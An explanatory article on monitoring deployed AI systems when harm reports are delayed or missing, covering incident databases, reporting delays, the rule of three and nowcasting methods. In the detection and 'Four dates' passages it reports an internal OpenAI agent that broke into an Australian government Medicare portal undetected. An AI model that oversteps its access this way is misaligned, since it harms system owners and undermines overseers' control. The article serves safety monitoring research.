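# Monitoring deployed AI systems when harm reports are delayed, sparse or censored

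## What must happen before a harm appears as an incident report?

Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI system after its release to learn whether, and how often, it harms people. Developers test their systems before release, but the tests cover only the failures they thought of, and a chatbot with millions of users will be used in situations nobody anticipated. Much of the evidence about safety in use therefore comes from incident reporting, in which people who notice that a system has gone wrong report it to a company, a regulator, a journalist or a public database, and somebody counts the reports. Aviation and medicine have long used incident reporting, but it is new for AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no agreed definition of an "incident" as of July 2025. They use the word for both near misses and actual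 harm.

A harm event is one occasion on which a deployed AI system causes or contributes to harm, whether or not anyone notices. An incident report is a record of a harm event that reaches the body or database that counts them. A short list of incident reports may mean that a system is safe, or that many harm events happened but their records were lost before they could be counted.

### Six places to lose a harm

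*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. For example, if a hospital's scan-reading software misses a tumour, the resulting harm appears in the database only if it passes all six.

Someone must first discover that something went wrong, which with a missed tumour may not happen until the patient falls ill. Computer systems don't guarantee quick detection either. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the government's own systems did not detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Companies also miss failures in services they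 monitor. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, a share that excludes failures nobody detected.

Once the tumour is found, a doctor has to connect the miss with the software. This step, attribution, depends on whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which sometimes can't be established. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. Refused applicants see only their own refusals, nobody notices the pattern, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

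Then a record must exist and survive. The hospital needs the software's output for that scan, and may not have kept it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that logs of a system's inputs and outputs may capture too little, or may be destroyed or corrupted. For example, if an assistant gives dangerous advice based on text its user pasted in, and nobody kept the text, nobody can later work out why it gave that advice. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even where the law requires reporting.

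Disclosure means passing the record of a harm from whoever holds it to someone who reports it. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the record is a private conversation. Mengesha and colleagues count this among the harms that are too private or diffuse for individual incident reports to capture.

After a harm is reported publicly, the report must still get into an incident database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists court rulings only as a source to add later. If a patient harmed by an AI system sues the hospital and wins, but no news outlet covers the case, the harm stays out of the monitor.

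Finally, a harm must fall within the database's scope. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and researchers, declined to class a news story about altered street signs that fool image classifiers as an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. No harm went uncounted in that case, but scope rules can also exclude real harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to file a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", which is separate from an incident. A study which found that the scan software missed more tumours in women than in men would be filed as an issue, even if its percentages represented hundreds of patients.

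The losses at each filter multiply, so if 68% of the harms reaching each filter passed it, only about 10% would pass all six. A fatal self-driving car crash has a good chance of passing every filter, while slow, scattered harm to people without lawyers or press attention has a poor chance. Incident reports therefore undercount harms overall and underrepresent the slow, scattered kind.

### Who keeps the count

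The number of filters that matter depends on who is counting incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors who submit sources, mostly news articles, and on editors who group the articles about one event under a single incident number. The AIID calls each article a "report", so its number of incidents, rather than reports, is the figure to compare with a number of harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a copy of the collection downloaded in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted one report, while a handful had submitted hundreds each. The AIID held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026.

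The OECD's monitor is more automated. A news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and everything else. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. The monitor's higher count doesn't necessarily mean better coverage. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a harm that journalists cover when it happens and again at trial can count twice. The OECD also acknowledges that the monitor probably holds only a subset of all incidents. MIT's incident tracker provides a third count, but it runs a language model over the AIID's reports, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

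Regulators use sources other than news coverage, including reports that companies are legally required to make. For vehicle crashes, these reports can be compared with the news. Developers also have their own logs, which can record harms that no journalist hears about. But the logs only record what happened inside the product, so they would not show a patient falling ill, for example. Sidhu and colleagues note that some harms, especially diffuse ones, are counted only if the people affected report them.

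### Four dates

Passing the filters takes time, so a harm has up to four dates: when it happened, when somebody discovered it, when the report reached the counting body, and when somebody confirmed it. Most records blur them. The Medicare breach is a rare case in which outsiders can see them separately, thanks to documents tabled in the Australian parliament. (The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this was not a failure of a released product.)

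According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent got in on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later and started checking the claim on 14 September. The government had publicly confirmed the breach by 24 September.

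Other harms surface much later even when no one is reluctant to report them. A coding assistant can write a security flaw that sits unnoticed in working software until an attacker finds it. If an analyst counts harms by the week the assistant did the work, the delay runs from the week it wrote the code. A missed diagnosis stays hidden until symptoms or a later scan reveal it. When an injury is disputed, as in the lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides, confirmation may have to wait for a court ruling, and it may never come if the parties settle without an admission. Some harms don't even have a clear start date. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm can be said to have ended.

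Databases usually record all this in a single date column. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to enter the date of the event if they can establish it, then the date harm first occurred, and, failing these, the date of a lawsuit, of the first public report or of an article's publication. This order is sensible for an archive, but it makes the column unreliable for measuring delay, because an incident dated by its first news story will seem to have been reported at once.

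### What is visible at the cut-off

Reporting delay is the time from a harm event to its report. Data are delayed when many reports have yet to arrive at the time of analysis, and sparse when there are so few reports that one more or one fewer would change the conclusions. In statistics, data are right-censored when the analyst knows that a case exists but has not yet seen its outcome. The term does not imply that anyone suppressed the data. Data are right-truncated when they include a harm only if its report has already arrived, so harms not yet reported are missing and leave no record in the data.

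Take five missed tumours, and an analyst who looks at the end of week 20:

| Case | Harm | Discovery | Report | In the incident database at week 20? | In the hospital's patient records at week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | week 2 | week 6 | week 9 | yes | outcome known |
| B | week 5 | week 28 | week 31 | no | patient listed, outcome unknown |
| C | week 17 | week 18 | week 19 | yes | outcome known |
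| D | week 11 | never | never | no | patient listed, outcome unknown |
| E | week 14 | week 18 | week 26 | no | outcome known |

The hospital has a list of everyone it scanned, so it knows that it is missing information about B and D, which are censored there. The database has no such list. It contains A and C, while B and E are truncated. B and E will enter the database eventually, but D never will.

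Truncation also makes reporting look faster than it is. The two reports already in the database took 7 and 2 weeks to arrive, an average of 4.5. The average for all four harms that somebody eventually reports is nearly 12 weeks. An analyst who relied on the 4.5-week average would conclude that almost all the reports had already arrived.

### From harms to an expected count

Even a complete set of reports would be hard to interpret alone. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count depends on how often each use causes harm, how much the system is used (exposure) and how likely people are to report harm. In a case study, they looked at how often chatbots failed US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, either by encouraging such thoughts or by not discouraging them. The AIID had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From usage data, they estimated 2.4 million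 such failures among about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and 4 million among about 12 million in 2025. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about a third while the incident count rose sixfold.

The exact values are unreliable. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and they apply failure rates that OpenAI measured on "challenging" conversations to all relevant conversations. Several of the 2025 matches are safety tests or general stories rather than individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues' uncertainty calculation gives a probability of only 58.6% that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. But correcting for these problems would still leave a very large gap between two incidents and millions of estimated failures.

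A formula keeps the ingredients apart. The expected number of reports by the end of week T is

R(T) = Σ n(w) × λ × π × F(T − w)

where Σ means adding up the result for every week w from the system's release to T. Here n(w) is the exposure in week w: the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, such as cases handled, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate λ (lambda) is the number of harm events per unit of exposure, so n(w) × λ gives the harms expected in that week. The reporting probability π (pi, here unrelated to circles) is the share of harm events that anyone ever reports, however late. F(d) is the share of those eventual reports that arrive within a time d of the harm, and T − w is the time that the harms of week w have had so far. In this simple form λ, π and the pattern of delays stay the same from week to week, and each harm produces at most one report.

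People outside the company see only the reports that have arrived. Developers, the firms that host their models and the firms that build applications on them hold the exposure figures. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) finds that governments and the public have little access to these figures. Even when exposure is known, λ and π enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the harm and halving the share reported leaves the expected count unchanged.

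In an invented example, an assistant handles 50,000 cases a week and causes harm in 1 case in 20,000, or 2.5 harms a week on average. Over 20 weeks, that is 1,000,000 cases and an expected 50 harms. If π is 10%, people will eventually report about 5 of them. Reporting delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 weeks, so F(d) = 1 − e^(−d/20). A report still outstanding therefore has about a 5% chance of arriving in any given week, however long it has been delayed. By the end of week 20, about 61% of the eventual reports from week 1 have arrived, but only about 5% of those from week 19. Across all 20 weeks, people have reported about 1.8 of the expected 50 harms.

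## What does an empty incident log show?

An empty incident log is evidence of safety only to the extent that harm would have produced reports by now, so the evidence is often weak. In the example, only about 1.8 reports are expected from 50 harms, so the assistant could easily have an empty log at the end of week 20. Its developer would go too far in taking that log as proof of safety, and a critic would go too far in dismissing it on the grounds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

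### Why silence counts for something

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts types of AI harm into six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic. The first, "No Evidenced Occurrence", covers harms with no recorded incidents, and the paper tells readers to interpret it as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". That is a sensible warning against complacency, but the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false if taken literally.

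A short argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, which Strevens (2008) restates in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, implies that an empty log is evidence of safety. If a report would be evidence of harm, it must be more likely when the system is harmful than when it is safe. In either case, the chances of getting a report and of getting none add up to 1, so an empty log must be less likely when the system is harmful.

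Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds of harm after silence = odds of harm before × P(silence | harm) ÷ P(silence | no harm)

P(silence | harm) is the probability of an empty log if the system is harmful. If the system never causes harm, the log is certain to be empty (ignoring false reports), so the last term is 1. If harms occur independently and R is the number of reports expected by now from a harmful system, the chance of getting none is e^(−R). An empty log therefore multiplies the odds that the system is harmful by e^(−R). The odds fall by about 10% when R is 0.1 and by about 95% when R is 3.

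Sober takes the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence. Strevens thinks the problem is that people can't agree on how weak it is. In his example, an expedition looks for a fossil of an intermediate form between two species and finds none. To judge how strongly this suggests the form never existed, scientists need to estimate the chance that such a creature would have left a fossil where the expedition dug, and they will disagree about that. They don't need the estimate if the expedition finds the fossil, because the fossil shows that the form existed.

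Incident logs have the same asymmetry. One verified report proves that the assistant can cause harm, even if nobody knows the reporting probability R, but how strongly an empty log counts as evidence against harm depends on R. Strevens also sets aside expeditions that never dig because the truck breaks down. The equivalent is a report form that doesn't work or an inbox that nobody reads. R is then zero, and an empty log doesn't change the odds that the assistant can cause harm.

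### The rule of three

An analyst often wants to know the highest harm rate that is plausible given an empty log. Doctors face the same problem with a new treatment that has so far harmed nobody, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave them a simple formula in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits their example. An existing contrast agent, used to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Radiologists try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction.

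If each patient has a chance p of reacting, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)^n. This falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 167 patients the upper bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would also have about a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record gives little reason to switch.

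The approximation is good enough for most purposes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) reports that it agrees with the exact bound to the nearest percentage point for samples above 30.

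The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because calculating that probability would require a starting probability, as in Bayes' rule.

The rule also assumes that cases are independent, that they all carry the same risk, and that the person counting sees every event. The last assumption is reasonable for a reaction that happens in front of a radiologist, but it fails badly for an AI system whose users may notice a harm months later and tell nobody.

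### Replacing exposure with effective exposure

To correct the rule for missing and late reports, an analyst can replace n with effective exposure, which is exposure multiplied by the chance that somebody would have reported a harm in it by now. The assistant's 1,000,000 cases range from new to 20 weeks old, and if they arrived evenly, the average of F over all of them is 1/e, or 0.37. With 10% reporting, effective exposure is therefore

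1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.37 ≈ 36,800 cases

The analyst has learned only as much as they would from 36,800 cases with instant and complete reporting. At a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, those cases would produce 1.84 reports on average, and the chance of no reports is e^(−1.84), or 16%. So about one in six assistants with this harm rate would have an empty log, even though the expected number of harms is 50.

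The uncorrected rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000,000, or 1 in 333,000, but the assistant's true harm rate is about 17 times higher. With effective exposure, the bound is about 1 in 12,300, which is above the true rate and allows for as many as 81 harms in the million cases. If the developer withdrew the assistant at week 20 and the analyst waited for every outstanding report, effective exposure would rise to 100,000 cases. If there were still no reports, the bound would fall only to 1 in 33,300.

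The same 16% can be used in Bayes' rule to update an analyst's estimate after an empty log. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that the assistant causes harm in 1 case in 20,000 and that it causes none. The empty log lowers the probability of harm from 50% to about 14%. But an analyst who started out 90% sure of the harm would still put its probability at 59%.

All of this is very sensitive to the reporting probability π:

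| Reporting probability π | Effective exposure at week 20 | Expected reports at λ = 1 in 20,000 | Chance of an empty log | 95% upper bound on λ after silence | Probability of harm after silence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 368,000 cases | 18.4 | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 123,000 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 36,800 cases | 1.84 | 16% | 1 in 12,300 | 14% |
| 1% | 3,680 cases | 0.18 | 83% | 1 in 1,230 | 45% |

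If people reported every harm, an empty log would be overwhelming evidence against this harm rate, even with the delays. But if they report only 1% of harms, an empty log is very weak evidence, and would lower an analyst's probability for this rate only from 50% to 45%.

Real reporting delays can be as long as those in the example. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incidents. If those delays were exponentially distributed, only about a sixth of eventual reports would arrive within 30 days of the harm. An empty log for a month that has just ended is therefore weak evidence that the month was safe.

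### When nobody knows how much goes unreported

The analyst needs to know π to use the table, but rarely does. Without π, an empty log limits only the product λ × π, which in the example is below about 1 in 123,000. The analyst has to divide that limit by π to get a bound on λ, so if π could be arbitrarily close to zero, λ could be arbitrarily high. An empty log therefore cannot bound the harm rate unless the analyst can defend a minimum value for π above zero. A second source of data on the same harms sometimes makes that possible.

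An analyst who can't defend a single value of π can assign probabilities to several. If π is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the chance that a harmful assistant leaves an empty log is the average of 16% and 83%, or about 50%. An empty log would then lower the probability that the assistant is harmful from an initial 50% to 33%. Averaging the two values of π first and calculating with 5.5% would wrongly give 27%, which exaggerates how reassuring the empty log is.

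An empty log should also change the analyst's estimate of the reporting rate, π. A harmful assistant is more likely to have an empty log when few people report, so if the assistant is harmful, an empty log raises the probability that π = 1% from 50% to 84%.

Strevens's objection applies here. Another analyst might give the 1% value a weight of 90% and correctly calculate a different answer from the same empty log. Mengesha and colleagues say that if the plausible range for an estimate of harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100, analysts should decline to give an estimate and treat that as a finding. That seems right for many AI harms. A developer who doesn't know whether users report one harm in two or one in a thousand has a 500-fold range, and should not publish a harm rate based on an empty log.

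Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that scientists who study the distant past use missing evidence even when they were unlikely to find any. He defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. On this approach, someone monitoring an AI system would treat an empty log as a reason to check whether users can find the report form and whether anyone reads what they send. This is good advice, but it doesn't make the empty log any stronger as evidence.

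### Should prior knowledge count?

The rule of three uses no existing knowledge about contrast agents. Winkler and colleagues object that people usually know a good deal, and that this knowledge matters more when there are no events to learn from. They suppose that a doctor expects the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. They turn this into a prior, a probability distribution that describes the doctor's beliefs before the first patient, which carries the same weight as 28 earlier patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

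That's a sixteenfold improvement from a prior equivalent to data from only 28 patients, which should make readers suspicious. Much of it comes from the shape of the distribution that Winkler and colleagues fit to the doctor's two statements. That distribution puts about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million, which the doctor never suggested. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors in the same family with the same average never push the 95% figure above 0.4%. But all these priors assume that the old agent is a good guide to the new one.

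Choosing a prior that expresses ignorance doesn't solve the problem. Statisticians use several such priors, which usually give similar answers but differ when there are zero events. For the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit on the risk can be anywhere from 1.8% to almost zero, depending on the prior. These priors also put half their weight on risks above 50%, which no doctor would consider plausible for a contrast agent.

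Some statisticians would leave out priors. In *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply* (2002), Wesley Eddings proposes reporting how well each possible rate fits the data and letting readers draw their own conclusions. If the reported range includes every rate that makes an empty log at least one-twentieth as likely as a rate of zero would, its upper limit is exactly the 95% bound. Winkler replied that somebody usually has to make a decision, which requires a probability. He wanted researchers to publish how well each rate fits, commit to a prior and show how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

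Winkler is right about decisions, because high bounds are not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate is no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper limit as the actual rate gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, which is lower than the 5.3% chance from a prior based on expert advice.

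A developer could make a similar mistake with AI by using the bound of 1 in 12,300 as the old assistant's harm rate. A replacement that harms 1 user in 15,000 would then look like an improvement, even though the old assistant may have been harmless. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that adding bounds together compounds their pessimism. If a log has no reports in any of ten categories of harm, the bound for all harms together is 3/n, but adding the ten separate bounds gives 30/n.

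So prior knowledge should count, but whoever uses it has to say where it came from. For an AI system, the obvious source is the previous model's record. Using it assumes that the new model fails in the same ways and as often as the old one, and checking whether it does is a large part of the purpose of monitoring. If that record consists of incident reports, it is also missing the same kinds of harm as the new log.

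### Why very rare harms defeat the method

Some harms are so severe that even a tiny rate is unacceptable. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below λ requires an effective exposure of 3/λ with no events. Suppose the developer of the assistant wants to show that it causes some catastrophic error in fewer than 1 in 10 million cases. With 10% reporting, and enough time for every report to arrive, that would take 300 million cases, or 115 years at 50,000 cases a week.

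Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers then had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, or three months for 5,000 cars. People report nearly all fatal crashes quickly, so the effective exposure is almost equal to the miles driven. But the calculation assumes that the risk per mile stays constant. If the company changes the software halfway through, the earlier miles count in full only if the new version is as dangerous as the old one.

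*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that the reliability required of the most critical software is often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. According to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the immediate trigger for that work was a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, a single computer would have to run without failing for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate this, and a thousand copies running at once would need about 340 years.

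A clean record is even weaker evidence about the future than these numbers suggest. If an analyst starts with a flat prior, which treats all harm rates as equally plausible, then after n cases without a harm, the chance that the next m cases will also be free of harm is n/(n + m). So there is only an even chance that the next n cases will be free of harm. To be 95% sure of a clean year ahead, the analyst would need 19 clean years, each with the same number of cases.

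Strigini and other researchers later developed a partial answer called conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor use prior knowledge without specifying a whole distribution. Suppose that, from a car's design and testing, an assessor is 90% confident that its fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and has no further opinion. Many priors fit that description, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. That prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, where it takes the most miles without a death to rule out. Even with this prior, the assessor reaches 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers after 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

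The saving depends entirely on the assessor's initial 90% confidence. An assessor who was only 50% confident would need about 300 million miles, more than under the rule of three. The method avoids the arbitrary shape that Winkler and colleagues had to choose for their prior, but the assessor still has to justify the initial confidence with evidence other than the clean record. An initial confidence of 90% may be reasonable for a simple device with a design that engineers can check line by line, but it would be much harder to defend for a chatbot that answers questions nobody thought to test.

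## How can reports that have not yet arrived be allowed for?

An analyst who knows how quickly reports arrive can estimate how many are still to come. The effective exposure of 36,800 cases relied on the average delay of 20 weeks given in the example. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the delays from the reports already received, which overrepresent short delays.

### Why the newest period looks safest

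Older harms have had more time to be reported. If the developer charts the assistant's reports at week 20 by the week the harm happened, the counts will therefore fall towards the present, even though the assistant is as harmful in week 19 as in week 1. If the developer redraws the chart at week 30, 42% of week 19's reports will have arrived, up from 5%, so week 19 will look much worse than it did, and the newest weeks will again look safe.

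The developer could instead count reports by the week they arrive, which removes the slope. But the reports that arrive in a given week concern harms from many earlier weeks, so the effects of a dangerous update would show up late and gradually. Epidemiologists often count by the date of the event and correct for the reports that are still missing. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project that counts genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus by the date the specimen was collected. Laboratories keep adding sequences to past dates for weeks, so the project asks forecasters to estimate each of the previous 31 days as well as the next ten. Databases of armed conflict also have reporting delays. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) warns that forecasters who treat the newest counts as complete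 are likely to underestimate their uncertainty.

Averaging the delays of the reports received so far underestimates the true average delay because, as with the missed tumours, right truncation leaves out the slow reports. In the running example, the reports received by the end of week 20 have an average delay of about 5.6 weeks, compared with a true average of 20. An analyst who used 5.6 weeks would conclude that 73% of the eventual reports had arrived, when the true share is 37%, and would expect about 2.5 reports in the end instead of 5. The error shrinks slowly with waiting, and after 100 weeks the average delay of the reports received would still be only about 15 weeks.

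### Estimating the delays backwards

*Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, by Höhle and an der Heiden, sets out and extends a solution that the statistician J. F. Lawless published in 1994. Nobody can yet know what share of last month's harms will take two months to report, so the analyst looks only at harms that are at least two months old and calculates what share of the reports that arrived within two months took exactly two. Truncation can't distort this share, because all the reports it covers have had time to arrive.

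Suppose a developer has three months of reports and sorts them by the month of the harm. The figures are running totals:

| Month of harm | Reports in the same month | Reports after 1 month | Reports after 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | unknown |
| 3 | 8 | unknown | unknown |

Epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle. The latest totals are 20, 18 and 8, so harm seems to have fallen by 60% between month 1 and month 3. Lawless's method corrects them in four steps:

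1. Start with the longest delay, two months. Only month 1 is old enough, and 4 of its 20 reports took two months, a share of 0.20.
2. Move to a delay of one month. Months 1 and 2 are both old enough. Together they had 34 reports within one month, of which 12 took exactly one month, a share of 0.353.
3. Work out F, the share of eventual reports that arrive within each delay. Assume that all reports arrive within two months, so F(2) = 1. Then F(1) = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, and F(0) = 0.80 × (1 − 0.353) = 0.518.
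4. Divide each month's latest total by the share that should have arrived. Month 2 becomes 18 ÷ 0.80 = 22.5, and month 3 becomes 8 ÷ 0.518 = 15.5.

The fall from month 1 to month 3 shrinks from 60% to about 23%. In general notation, the shares in the first two steps are

g(d) = P(delay = d | delay ≤ d) = f(d) ÷ F(d)

where f(d) is the share of eventual reports that take exactly d. Statisticians call g(d) the reverse-time hazard, and F(d) is the product of 1 − g(i) over every delay i longer than d.

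Ignoring truncation would have given a different answer. Of the 46 reports received, 30 (65%) arrived in the same month as the harm. Dividing month 3's 8 reports by 0.65 gives only 12.3, which still looks like a fall of 39%.

Even the corrected fall of 23% may be noise. If month 3 were as harmful as month 1, with 20 eventual reports expected, there would still be about a 29% chance of receiving 8 or fewer during month 3. Three more reports that month would have raised its estimate to 21, a small rise instead of a fall.

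### The insurers' chain ladder

Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet. They call these claims "incurred but not reported", and the standard way to estimate them is the chain-ladder method. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, called it probably the most popular method, mainly because it is simple.

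The method multiplies each incomplete total by growth factors taken from older periods. To get the factor from one column of the triangle to the next, the insurer adds up both columns, using only the rows that have figures in both, and divides:

- from the same month to one month later: (16 + 18) ÷ (10 + 12) = 1.55
- from one month later to two months later: 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25

The month 2 count becomes 18 × 1.25 = 22.5, and the month 3 count becomes 8 × 1.55 × 1.25 = 15.5. These match Lawless's answers because each growth factor is 1 ÷ (1 − g). For example, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25.

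Mack showed that the chain ladder assumes that each total's expected growth is proportional to its current size, by a factor that depends only on its age, and that the periods are independent of each other. A companion paper, *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997), rejects the impression that the method needs almost no assumptions.

Mack also derived a standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be. In his example of mortgage-guarantee insurance, it was 26% of the estimated reserve for all years combined but 133% for the newest year. Such a large error for the newest year is a serious limitation for safety monitoring, where people mostly want to know about the newest period. Mack adds that the standard error doesn't include the risk that the model is wrong or that the future won't resemble the past.

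### A test in a real outbreak

Nowcasting means estimating how many events have already happened from the reports received so far. Researchers can check a nowcast only if the final count becomes known, as it did after Germany's 2011 outbreak of *E. coli* from contaminated sprouts. The outbreak caused 855 cases of HUS, a dangerous complication. Hospitals reported cases to local health departments, which passed the reports through state departments to the national public-health institute. The median delay was five to six days.

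After the outbreak, Höhle and an der Heiden compared 330 nowcasts with the true numbers of hospitalisations. Lawless's method gave 95% intervals based on a bell curve, and the true number fell outside them 16% of the time instead of 5%. With a Bayesian version that treated cases as whole numbers and corrected for truncation, the true number fell outside the intervals 5% of the time. The bell curve is a poor approximation when a day has only a handful of cases, and most AI systems will have far fewer reports than this outbreak did.

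Höhle and an der Heiden didn't evaluate nowcasts for the three most recent days because they considered those nowcasts too dominated by chance to communicate. Reports of some AI harms are delayed by months, so the period without usable nowcasts could cover much of a model's time on the market.

Public-health agencies still make little use of nowcasting. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* attributes this to complexity, poor documentation and technical barriers, and provides free software with a simple default method.

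### How slow are reports of AI incidents?

Abraham and colleagues applied a nowcasting correction to the AI Incident Database. They measured each delay from the incident date to the report date and dropped records with negative delays or delays over five years, typically 8–13% of records.

Reporting delays for autonomous vehicles vary widely around the 170-day average. Of the three distributions that Abraham and colleagues tried, a log-normal fitted best, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, here with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. Under this fit, half the reports arrive within e^2.84, or about 17 days, and 59% within 30 days, but 18% take more than six months and 12% more than a year.

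A month with few reports about self-driving cars is therefore better evidence that few incidents occurred than the exponential assumption suggested, although the last reports take longer to arrive. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the most recent six months, because 95% of the delays they observed were six months or less. However, their fitted curve implies that nearly a fifth of reports are still outstanding after six months, which would justify correcting more months.

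Deepfake incidents seem to be reported much faster. For incidents after 2021, the median delay was 1 day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% entered the record within four months. Abraham and colleagues corrected the counts for the newest four months, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five.

Delays for deepfakes from before 2019 were often several years, because people discovered them in retrospect. Some of the apparent improvement since then may be due to truncation. The data end in September 2025, so they can't include a deepfake from 2024 that somebody discovers in 2028. Truncation alone is unlikely to explain a median as short as one day, since viral deepfakes attract press coverage almost immediately.

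These delays mostly measure how quickly the press reports the harms it covers. They leave out harms that never reach the database. In the same paper's comparison of the database with California crash records, delay did not explain why the two disagreed. The measured delays are also too short wherever editors dated an incident by its first news story.

Researchers of armed conflict have a better way to measure delays. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* used weekly copies of a conflict database from June 2024 to June 2025 to record the week in which each African event first appeared. An AI incident database could do the same with little effort by saving a dated copy every week. Its editors would still have to establish when each harm happened, but they would know the week it entered the count.

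### When the correction fails

All these methods assume that new harms will be reported as quickly as old ones were. In the German outbreak this stopped being true on 23 May 2011, when authorities asked health departments to pass on suspected HUS cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and delays fell sharply. For the most recent days, a method that ignored truncation then did better than one that corrected for it, because its bias towards short delays happened to match the faster reporting. In simulated data with constant delays, the method that corrected for truncation was better throughout.

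A new reporting law could have the same effect on AI incidents. Suppose a law takes effect in month 3 of the triangle and raises the share of reports that arrive in the same month as the harm from 52% to 80%. The 8 reports received that month imply 10 in total, so harm has halved since month 1. The chain ladder still estimates 15.5, a fall of only 23%.

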